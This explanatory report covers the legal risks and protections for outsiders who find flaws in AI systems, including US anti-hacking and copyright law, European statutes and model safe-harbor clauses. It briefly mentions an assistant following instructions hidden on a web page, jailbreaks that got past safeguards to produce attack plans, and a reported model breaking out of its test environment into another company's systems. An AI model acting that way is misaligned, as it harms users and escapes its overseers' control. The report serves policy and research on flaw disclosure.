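# Protecting and rewarding outsiders who find flaws in AI systems

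## Who finds flaws in AI systems and what they risk

Companies that develop AI systems test them before and after release, but much of what the public knows about their faults comes from outsiders: academics, security researchers, journalists, government investigators and ordinary users. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits such people with prompting congressional hearings, several successful lawsuits, and recalls and redesigns of algorithms already in use. Most outsiders work uninvited. A company that dislikes their findings can close their accounts, threaten to sue them or ignore their reports, and it usually owes them no payment. People in two older fields have dealt with versions of the same problem: those who report security holes in software, and volunteers who expose errors and fraud in published research.

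### What counts as a flaw

The basic vocabulary comes from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common form for reporting problems in AI systems. The paper defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is the broadest of the paper's terms, and it applies whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a language that was rare in its training text. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses of this kind among the discoveries that outsiders made after release.

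An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The FLARE-AI paper defines both *hazard* and *vulnerability* as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, and security professionals use the second. A facial-recognition system that misidentifies people of some ethnic groups far more often than others is a hazard, since it can lead to a wrongful arrest without any attacker. An AI assistant that reads a web page and follows instructions hidden there, such as to forward the user's email to a stranger, has a vulnerability. The distinction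 matters because many reporting channels accept only some of these categories.

### Four kinds of people

A *finder* is anyone outside the developer who discovers a flaw, invited or not. There are three kinds of finders, and a fourth group, employees who blow the whistle, also reveals flaws.

| Who | What they can see | What a company can do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvited finder | What any customer sees: prompts and answers | Suspend the account, sue or threaten to sue, ignore the report |
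| Bounty hunter | Usually the same, sometimes a system open only to invited testers | Rule the report out of scope, refuse payment, end the invitation |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract grants, which may include unreleased models and internal records | Restrict access, block publication, hire someone else next time |
| Employee who blows the whistle | Internal tests, messages and decisions | Dismiss the employee, withhold shares, enforce a confidentiality agreement |

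Bounty hunters are named after the *bug bounty*, a payment that a company offers outsiders for flaw reports that meet its published rules. A *hired auditor* is an outside person or firm that examines a developer's systems or practices under contract with the developer. The term "third party" does not reliably distinguish hired auditors from uninvited finders. The FLARE-AI paper reserves it for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones "second-party", while Raji and colleagues note that some people use it for a consultant the company pays. The contract matters more than the label because a company that selects and pays its auditor may also control what the auditor publishes.

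People who look for flaws without a company's invitation have the least protection. Testing a leading AI system generally requires an account, and the terms of service forbid many of the prompts that a safety test needs. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or an opportunity to appeal. A suspension also cuts the researcher off from other work on the same system. These risks create a *chilling effect*, in which people don't do or don't publish research because they fear the consequences. The group's evidence for this effect is partly informal, drawn from discussions among its members and their colleagues. It shows that the fear exists but doesn't measure how much research is lost.

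They propose two promises. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise that research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action, and a *technical safe harbor* is a promise that testers will not lose accounts or other access because of such research. Both would cover only *good-faith research*, meaning testing done to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of the seven leading developers whose policies the team reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

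Of the four, only employees can generally rely on employment law to protect them from *retaliation*, the harm that a criticized party or its supporters do to someone because of a finding. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models, protects employees who report violations of the statute, and staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents who warn of a catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. LawAI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that outside firms that evaluate models therefore get no protection, even when they take part in a government investigation. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident to the state, but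 the statute doesn't protect them for doing so.

European law protects more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors and suppliers, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a hired auditor there may have a claim. According to the legal journal eucrim, the directive covers reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. It still requires a working relationship, as does the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which is for people "professionally connected" to a provider. A stranger with an ordinary account has no such connection. In the United States, an amendment to the annual defense bill would extend federal protection to contractors of AI companies, but it was still only a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

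Employees are also at risk, even where a law protects them. SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk only when the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the state can fine employers at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. The company said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

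### Two older practices

Software security offers the closer comparison. Its central practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed deadline. A finder usually starts from the vendor's *vulnerability disclosure policy*, its published rules on what outsiders may test, how to report flaws and what they can expect in return. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, whose engineers reproduce it and issue a patch. If the flaw affects several vendors, or one of them does not reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. A public notice follows, often with a number in the CVE list, a shared catalog of known vulnerabilities. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues trace the practice back three decades and cite research showing that disclosure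 greatly speeds up the release of patches. The comparison with AI is fair because the parties are in much the same positions, with a company that controls the system and its repair, an outsider who has found a weakness, and criminals who may find it next.

AI flaws differ most from ordinary software flaws in how they are repaired. Engineers can usually reproduce a software flaw and patch it, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Companies also change the models they host without showing customers a new version number, so a finder may be unable to reproduce a flaw the next day. Further training or a filter may make a bad answer rarer without ruling it out. Many vendors have yet to adapt their policies to these differences. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure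 channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

The other comparison is with *sleuths*, people who look for errors or fraud in published research, usually unpaid and uninvited. Working from public material, they compare images across papers, check whether reported numbers are arithmetically possible, and search posted data for signs of tampering. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), a proposal for safeguarding survey data, mentions one social psychologist whose data contained suspiciously duplicated observations. A sleuth can write to the journal, which can correct or retract the paper, or to the author's university, which can investigate misconduct. Many also post their criticism on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The journal and the university both have a stake in the outcome, since the journal accepted the paper and the university employs its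 author. AI finders are in a similar position when they report to the company that built the system. The rewards are similar too. *Data-NoMAD* describes the incentives to uncover fraud as "quite weak", while a splashy research finding can bring its author wealth and prestige.

Research sleuths, however, criticize named people. An accusation of fabrication can end a career, while a report about a chatbot is mainly a criticism of a product, so personal reputation and defamation matter more in disputes over research. Sleuths also have two advantages over people who find flaws in AI systems. They can read a published paper without its author's permission, and explaining its flaws rarely helps anyone cause harm.

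### The case for outside testing, and for caution

Developers' own tests leave gaps, even though developers know their systems best. Customers use general-purpose systems in settings the developers never had in mind, and a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent all those customers. Raji and colleagues argue that in-house auditors, who choose what to examine, tend to concentrate on legal requirements, customers' concerns and whatever is easy to measure. A maker of policing software, for example, attends to what police departments want, while people in the neighborhoods under surveillance may have different worries. Companies also have a conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues recount how Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved critical to its product plans.

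Official testing can have similar blind spots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial-recognition systems but for years did not measure how their accuracy differed between demographic groups. That changed after Gender Shades, an outside audit associated with the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to the gap. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. More recently, in November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and generated plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

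These cases make it hard to argue that internal testing is enough, but they do not show how often outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. According to Stanford HAI, this is difficult to measure partly because companies do not release evaluations that others could reproduce.

Open testing can help people who want to misuse a system. A researcher probing a safeguard may type exactly what a criminal would type to defeat it, and the terms of service that hinder the researcher also give the company grounds for shutting out the criminal. A promise to leave testers alone could attract people who only pose as testers. Publishing flaws adds another risk. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues observe that people often post jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and warn that a central collection of flaw reports could become a target for attackers. These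 risks are good reasons to attach conditions to testing and to take care over what finders publish and when, but they are weaker reasons to ban outside testing, because a ban deters honest testers far more than people who already intend harm.

### An invented example

Suppose a doctoral student enters an unusual prompt into a chatbot and receives a stranger's name, home address and telephone number, apparently copied from the model's training text. The same prompt works on two other companies' chatbots. None of the three companies asked for the test, and the student has only an ordinary account with each. The leak is a flaw. It is also a vulnerability because a stalker could exploit it, and it becomes an incident if one does.

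A similar case has already happened. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to reproduce text from copyrighted books. On September 9, 2025, they notified the four companies and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the message. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. The invented student has a harder problem, because publishing a demonstration could expose the people whose data leaked.

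The student's position raises a number of questions:

- Did the testing break the law, or only the companies' terms of service?
- Has any of the companies promised not to sue or suspend a good-faith tester, and how far can the student rely on that promise?
- Should the report go to each company separately, to a coordinator, to a regulator or to all of them?
- What can the student do if one company fixes the flaw, another disputes it and the third never replies?
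- When may the student publish, in how much detail, and who would pay for a defense in court?
- Who will help if a company's supporters harass the student or complain to the university?
- Does any company owe the student money, and would accepting it mean keeping quiet?
- Will the finding count toward a doctorate or a job?
- If a company had hired the student as an auditor, would the student have seen more, and could the company have stopped publication?

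## Checking whether the testing is lawful

The student who got three chatbots to reveal personal data probably broke three contracts but may not have broken any law. A company can enforce a contract by closing an account or suing, but several laws that might apply carry prison sentences. A finder should start with the terms of service, which a safety test is most likely to break, and then check the laws on unauthorized access, bypassing technical locks, privacy and illegal material. American law matters even to finders abroad because most leading developers are American.

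### The terms of service

Anyone who opens an account to test a chatbot accepts the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaching a company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do, also breaches those terms. The policies generally forbid more than the law does, including prompts that draw out undesirable but legal answers. OpenAI's terms, for example, have prohibited users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A successful jailbreak test breaches terms like these, whatever the tester's motive.

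Breaking a contract is not a crime, and a company that sued over a handful of prompts would have trouble proving that the prompts caused it any loss. But courts do enforce website terms. In 2022, a federal appeals court found serious doubts about whether the main federal anti-hacking law barred a firm called hiQ Labs from collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, the trial court nonetheless found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

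The student's few prompts are very different from hiQ's automated collection for profit, and the most likely penalty is a closed account. Even so, the student should save a dated copy of each company's terms, because companies change them, and log every prompt, because a complete log is good evidence of what the tester was trying to do. The student should also check whether any of the three companies has publicly promised not to pursue researchers for such breaches.

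### Unauthorized access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal anti-hacking law. It punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can generally sue once it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating what happened.

This wording clearly covers a thief who guesses passwords, but it is much less clear whether it covers a customer who logs in properly and then breaks the terms of service. If breaking the terms ended the customer's authorization, every forbidden prompt could be a federal crime. Two court rulings make that reading hard to defend.

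In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to open fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms forbade false accounts, so the researchers sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution was deterring them. In 2020 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a website's terms would not, by itself, violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers' plan was therefore not a crime. The reasoning helps researchers, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

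The Supreme Court interpreted the statute a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It asked whether the "gates" to that information were up or down for him. They were up because he was allowed to use the database, and his improper purpose did not matter. The majority warned that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

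The student used valid accounts and typed into a box open to every customer, so the gates seem to have been up. The company could reply that it had trained its model to withhold personal data, and that the prompt forced open a closed gate. This argument is not very convincing, because training changes what a model is likely to write but doesn't block access to a file or database. *Van Buren* does not settle the matter, though, because the Court left open in a footnote whether a gate must be technical or can also be a rule in a contract or policy.

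The risk rises quickly once a finder goes beyond ordinary prompting. If the chatbot had revealed an employee's password, using it to look around the company's servers would be the kind of access Congress meant to prohibit. Continuing after a company has said to stop is also dangerous. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, although breaching Facebook's terms alone would not have been a violation. A student who receives such a letter should stop testing that system and talk to a lawyer.

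### What the Justice Department has promised

In May 2022, after years of legal threats and lawsuits against academics who studied computer security, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. The department's definition is narrower than the general idea of good-faith research, because it covers only security flaws and requires that the tester access the computer solely to look for, investigate or correct them. The policy also discourages prosecutors from bringing cases based only on a breach of a website's terms. Calling oneself a researcher is not enough to qualify. The department's example is someone who looks for vulnerabilities to extort money from the owners.

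The policy gives the hypothetical student real protection, because a prompt that reveals home addresses is a security flaw by most definitions and the student intends to report it. But the policy is guidance to federal prosecutors, so the department can withdraw it and a defendant cannot enforce it in court.

It also doesn't stop a company from suing under the same statute, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. Most states have their own computer crime laws. California's, for instance, punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and takes or uses its data "without permission", and courts need not read that phrase the way the Supreme Court read the federal law.

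Limiting protection to "security" research leaves another gap. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy point out that people also test AI systems for other faults, such as discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. That work is not necessarily security research, so the existing protections may not cover it. Suppose the student had instead found that the chatbots gave worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names. That finding might matter as much to the public, but it would fit the department's definition poorly. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the definition themselves to cover attempts to draw out any behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. Geiger and Chopra reported after the 2024 copyright ruling that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws,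 which suggests it also saw a gap.

### Circumvention and the 2024 copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film or the lock on software. AI models run on copyrighted software, so researchers worried that getting past a model's safeguards might count as circumvention, even if they copied nothing.

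Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular activities from this ban. Security researchers already had an exemption. In the proceeding that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for a similar one for "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for bias and other harmful or unwanted output. Support came from a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office calling for specific protection for AI research.

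The Librarian acknowledged the value of such testing but refused the exemption, in part because the Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 did not apply to the main techniques at issue. According to Geiger and Chopra, the Office did not regard any of these as circumvention:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection (instructions slipped into the text a model reads) to get past a model's guardrails;
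- opening a new account after the company has banned or suspended the old one;
- getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time.

The refusal therefore helped the researchers in one respect. If a company threatens the student with section 1201 over a prompt, the student's lawyer can cite the government's own copyright experts. Geiger and Chopra, whose Center runs the Hacking Policy Council, had lobbied for this clarification and present the outcome as mostly good news, but they say only that researchers who use these techniques alone "may not be liable". The Office's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and an exemption would have given researchers firmer protection.

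The ruling also doesn't make these techniques safe under other laws. Opening a second account after a ban may not count as circumvention under copyright law, but *Power Ventures* suggests that it could be unauthorized access under the CFAA, particularly if the company has told the researcher in writing that they are no longer welcome.

Section 1201 still matters to researchers who break digital locks, such as the encryption on an AI model stored inside a phone. The existing exemption may cover this work if the purpose is to find security holes, but Geiger and Chopra think the ban probably still applies if the purpose is to measure bias. Exemptions last three years, so the next ruling is due in October 2027. A new request would do better to focus on cases like this one, because the Office has already decided that ordinary prompting needs no exemption.

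### Privacy law

The student now has a stranger's name, address and telephone number on a laptop. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), storing them counts as processing personal data, even if a chatbot supplied them. The regulation has an exemption for purely personal or household activity, which doesn't cover a doctoral project. It makes some allowances for research, but a researcher still needs a lawful basis for holding the data and must keep no more than the work requires. A student at a European university should speak to its data protection officer early on. American privacy statutes mostly regulate businesses or particular kinds of records, such as medical files, so an American student faces less legal risk. The university may still require an ethics review because the research involves identifiable people.

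Privacy law makes it harder to gather proof. A company will take a report more seriously if it contains fifty leaked addresses than if it contains one, but each extra address means collecting another stranger's data. The student can avoid much of this problem by testing whether the prompt brings up their own details, or those of colleagues who have agreed to take part. They can also have a script count the answers that contain something shaped like a telephone number and discard the text. The student might then keep one or two redacted examples, with the exact prompt and the time, so that the company can reproduce the leak on its own systems.

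### Material that is a crime to possess

Good faith gives little legal protection to someone whose testing produces sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exception for research, though it allows a narrow defense to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. Nobody should test whether an image generator will produce such material without explicit legal authority, however useful the answer would be. The British government accepted that this restriction leaves a gap in safety testing when it proposed, in November 2025, to let authorized testers check whether AI models can produce these images.

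Text can also be illegal to possess. In Britain it is an offense to collect or hold information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, and a successful test for bomb-making instructions could produce such information. Academic research and journalism can count as a reasonable excuse, but a hobbyist would find it harder to establish one. Rules differ so much between countries that a finder who plans to test for dangerous content should get legal advice before starting.

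The student was not looking for any of this but could still come across it, because a prompt that draws out training data may draw out anything the data contained. If an illegal image appears, the student should stop and not save it, screenshot it or send it to the company as evidence. Hotlines and the police have procedures for such reports.

### Protection by statute in other countries

Some European countries have gone further than the Justice Department by writing protection for security researchers into law, so prosecutors cannot simply withdraw it.

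| Country | Legal position | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force since 2023, revised in 2024 | No intent to harm; do only what is needed to confirm the flaw; notify the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours, with a full report within 72; publish only with the center's consent |
| Portugal | Decree-law of December 2025 | Report at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center; no phishing, malware or disruption; no profit beyond normal pay; delete any data within 10 days of the fix |
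| Germany | Justice ministry draft of November 2024; no vote before the 2025 election | Intend to find a flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office; access only as far as necessary |
| Britain | Government promise; no published draft as of May 2026 | Reported plan: scanning only, by accredited British nationals |

Protection under the Belgian and Portuguese laws depends on what a person did, so students, hobbyists and professionals can all qualify if they meet the conditions. But the conditions are demanding. A Belgian student would have one day to notify three companies and the national center, and would need the center's permission to publish. Both laws deal with security vulnerabilities, so a test for unfair answers may fall outside them. Neither law would stop an American company from suing in an American court.

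In Germany, the governing coalition collapsed in the same month that the ministry published its draft. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised in its program to provide legal certainty for security research.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no defense for research. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one, according to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee debated a clause that would have made ministers review the need for a defense within twelve months (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). Its supporters withdrew it after ministers gave assurances about their plans. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's planned laws, included reform of the act, but The Record's *UK moves to shield security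 researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that there was still no draft and that it was unclear whether the reform would include a formal defense.

A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the proposals, based on accounts from people officials had briefed. The defense would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, so they could not confirm it was real or check how serious it was, although owners routinely ask for that proof before they act. They would also have to do the testing themselves rather than direct junior staff. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, a group officials put at about 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce. The student would fail to meet nearly all of these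 conditions. Prompting a chatbot is not scanning, and few doctoral students hold a professional accreditation.

Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the British government, objected that rules of this kind would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Record's sources understood the government to be worried that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. The industry replies that Belgium, Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble convicting criminals as a result. This is the industry's own account, and an absence of complaints is weak evidence. Still, the government should have to explain why Britain needs tighter limits than those countries.

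Some British researchers already rely on informal assurances. One told a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation, and the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups object that nobody can buy insurance or instruct staff on the basis of such assurances. The American policy is more dependable because it is written down, but researchers still depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

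### New state laws and the White House's advice

American states have been passing laws on the most powerful AI models, which might have protected the people who test them. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) looked at ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to do such things as publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates a new offense or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses one of these models.

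Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, was mainly concerned with people who use an AI model to test other systems, such as a consultant who asks a chatbot to sort the results of a scan that a client ordered. Its review argues that the bills could hurt such people indirectly, because a developer with a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request about hacking, and most of the bills give the developer no reason to ask whether the user has permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that the companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. It also accepts that the harms the bills address are far beyond what an ordinary test would cause. California's SB 53 and the measures modeled on it, for instance, apply the same catastrophic threshold that limits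 SB 53's whistleblower protection.

The argument applies at least as well to people who test the models themselves, because their prompts can look just like an attacker's. A nervous developer may close their accounts without asking who they are.

The bills differ in which security tests they could count as cyberattacks. Michigan's would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and doesn't mention whether the target's owner agreed to the test. California's covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test directed by a person, but could include an automated scan done with the owner's consent. Connecticut's definition is the most useful to researchers, because it counts access as a cyberattack only if it was unauthorized or went beyond what the owner had allowed. This keeps authorized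 tests out of the risks that a developer must plan for, but it doesn't forbid the developer to treat them as misuse.

Three months later, on 12 November 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force advised federal agencies to protect AI companies by limiting their regulatory liability for at least the next twelve months, so that they would be more willing to report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account of a private meeting to an unnamed administration official. The officials reportedly said that the old standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents could discourage the sharing of important information. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they must report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

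Researchers have made the same argument for years, because people who expect to be punished for reporting a problem tend to keep it to themselves. Congress accepted a version of it in 2015, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gave organizations that share cybersecurity information broad protection from liability. The advice Eastland describes is for companies reporting their own incidents, and her account doesn't extend it to outsiders. If it works as intended, a company that tells a regulator about the leak the student found could be less likely to be punished for it, but the student would have no new protection.

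### How legal fear affects the work

The best evidence on how these laws affect people comes from interviews. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them, including journalists, academics, lawyers, and company and government staff. Some of the outside auditors feared that collecting data without a platform's cooperation would break its terms and lead to legal action or retaliation. The CFAA worried them most, but they also mentioned the GDPR and other privacy laws.

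This fear hinders testing even when nobody sues. One journalist described the CFAA as "an incredible legal hangover" and complained about how much legal work it took to start even one tool. A large newspaper can pay for that work, but a doctoral student usually can't. An auditor from a civil society group said that organizations often ask about their liability for audits, and that this is one reason they hire outsiders instead of doing the work themselves. The auditor also expected attacks on researchers to increase once their work became threatening enough.

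Auditors have some grounds for concern. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let volunteers share data from their own accounts. The company described the data collection as "unauthorized", the same word the CFAA uses. It also suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission had forced it to act, and withdrew that claim only after the commission called it inaccurate.

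Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions that suggest similar effects among people who test generative AI. Some researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test. Others choose milder attacks, such as testing text when images would reveal more, or share their most sensitive results with only a few close contacts. If this is common, the flaws that reach the public will tend to be the less serious ones.

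Neither source can show how common it is. Ojewale and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional networks and referrals, starting with people who had already carried out notable audits. Someone who gave up on a project after reading the terms of service, or never started one, would be unlikely to appear in such a sample, so the interviews may understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because people who have had trouble with a platform may be keener to talk. Twenty-two of the interviews were in North America and five in Europe. The questions were about tools and obstacles in general, and the paper doesn't report how many interviewees were worried about the law. A better study would survey a broad sample of researchers about which projects they had dropped and why, or compare the number of flaw reports before and after a country changed its law.

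People's fears about the law are also not always accurate. The paper warns that an auditor who violates a platform's terms may be criminally liable under the CFAA, which is a broader reading than *Sandvig* or *Van Buren* supports. Better legal advice might therefore ease some of the fear at little cost. The rest has a sound basis, because a company can still sue for breach of contract, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. The journalist who complained about legal work wanted the statute itself changed. In this journalist's view, an exemption from the CFAA would help more than the access to platform data promised under European law, because platforms required to provide such access in the past have always found a way to make it useless for holding them to account.

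## Writing a company promise not to punish researchers

A company can remove much of the risk that researchers face when they test its systems. It holds most of the civil claims that worry them and decides whose accounts to close, so it can promise in advance not to sue them or close their accounts for this work. Longpre and 22 colleagues published detailed model wording for such a promise in March 2024. It sets out a legal safe harbor, a technical safe harbor and the duties that researchers accept in return.

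### The legal clauses

The company begins by promising not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. Ruling out threats is important because a lawyer's letter would stop most doctoral students and costs the company very little to send.

Three clauses then deal with particular claims:

- The company gives up any claim under section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks.
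- It declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms of use that would forbid the research, but only for that research.

The declaration of authorization may be the most valuable of these, because a hacking claim depends on showing that the access was unauthorized. It could even help in a criminal case, since a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a tester lacked permission if the system's owner had given it in writing. Longpre and colleagues, however, present their safe harbor as protection from civil suits only, and ask governments to deal with criminal liability through statutes or policies like the Justice Department's.

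In the last legal clause, the company promises that if someone else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In the invented example, the person suing might be the owner of a website whose customers' addresses ended up in the training text. A statement from the chatbot's developer would help the student, but the clause doesn't require the company to pay for a lawyer.

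GitHub, which hosts software code, goes further in the terms of its bug bounty. Before sharing details of a report with another affected company, GitHub gets that company to commit not to take legal action against the finder. It shares the finder's name only with the finder's written permission. AI developers would do well to copy this, because the same prompt can work on several companies' models.

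### The account clauses

The promise about accounts is weaker. The company will make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts for good-faith research, which allows for mistakes by automated filters. Firmer commitments support this promise, including one not to limit research because the results could hurt the company's interests. The company must let researchers apply for access and provide independent, timely review of their proposals. It must also offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts, and restore any account it penalized for good-faith research.

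### What researchers owe in return

Researchers may investigate any behavior of the AI system, including behavior the usage policy forbids. In exchange, they must test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt services, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of that data.

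That last duty reasonably requires the student to stop at the first stranger's address, but deleting every copy would leave the student without evidence if the company could not reproduce the leak and denied it had happened. A better clause would let the finder keep one redacted example until the company confirms the flaw.

The value of all these clauses depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call this the most important condition of the legal safe harbor, and say the decision must not be at the company's "sole discretion". Under their proposal, researchers could defend their conduct in court. If the company were the only judge, the promise would be least reliable for the researchers most likely to need it, those whose findings embarrassed the company.

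### What seven developers offered in 2024

The seven developers whose policies the group compared all fell short of full protection, but in different ways.

| Developer | Legal safe harbor in early 2024 | Appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, later extended to academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Google | None | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at Anthropic's sole discretion | No |
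| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at Meta's sole discretion | No |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but its usage policy allowed stress tests if testers reported harmful output | No |

OpenAI extended its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the proposal. The group still found the new wording ambiguous, but the change shows that a company can widen its promise quickly when it wants to. Meta's safe harbor covered attacks that extracted training data from its Llama 2 model, so the invented student's finding would have qualified if Meta accepted that the student had acted in good faith.

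The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had other reasons for them.

It did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work, and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses also made it hard to open a new account. The model clauses would have required Midjourney to restore the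 account, but they don't mention refunds.

Midjourney also added a warning to its terms of service that if users knowingly infringe someone's copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this as an attempt to deter research into copying. The clause could equally have been aimed at ordinary infringers, but a researcher who has to make a model copy a frame from a film to prove that it can would have good reason to worry.

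### Five developers in late 2026

Safe harbors are now fairly common among companies whose policies mention AI issues. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which followed vendors' policies up to August 2025, found safe harbor clauses in 67% of these policies, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbor usually protects only the research that its policy covers, and only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Google refused such reports on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

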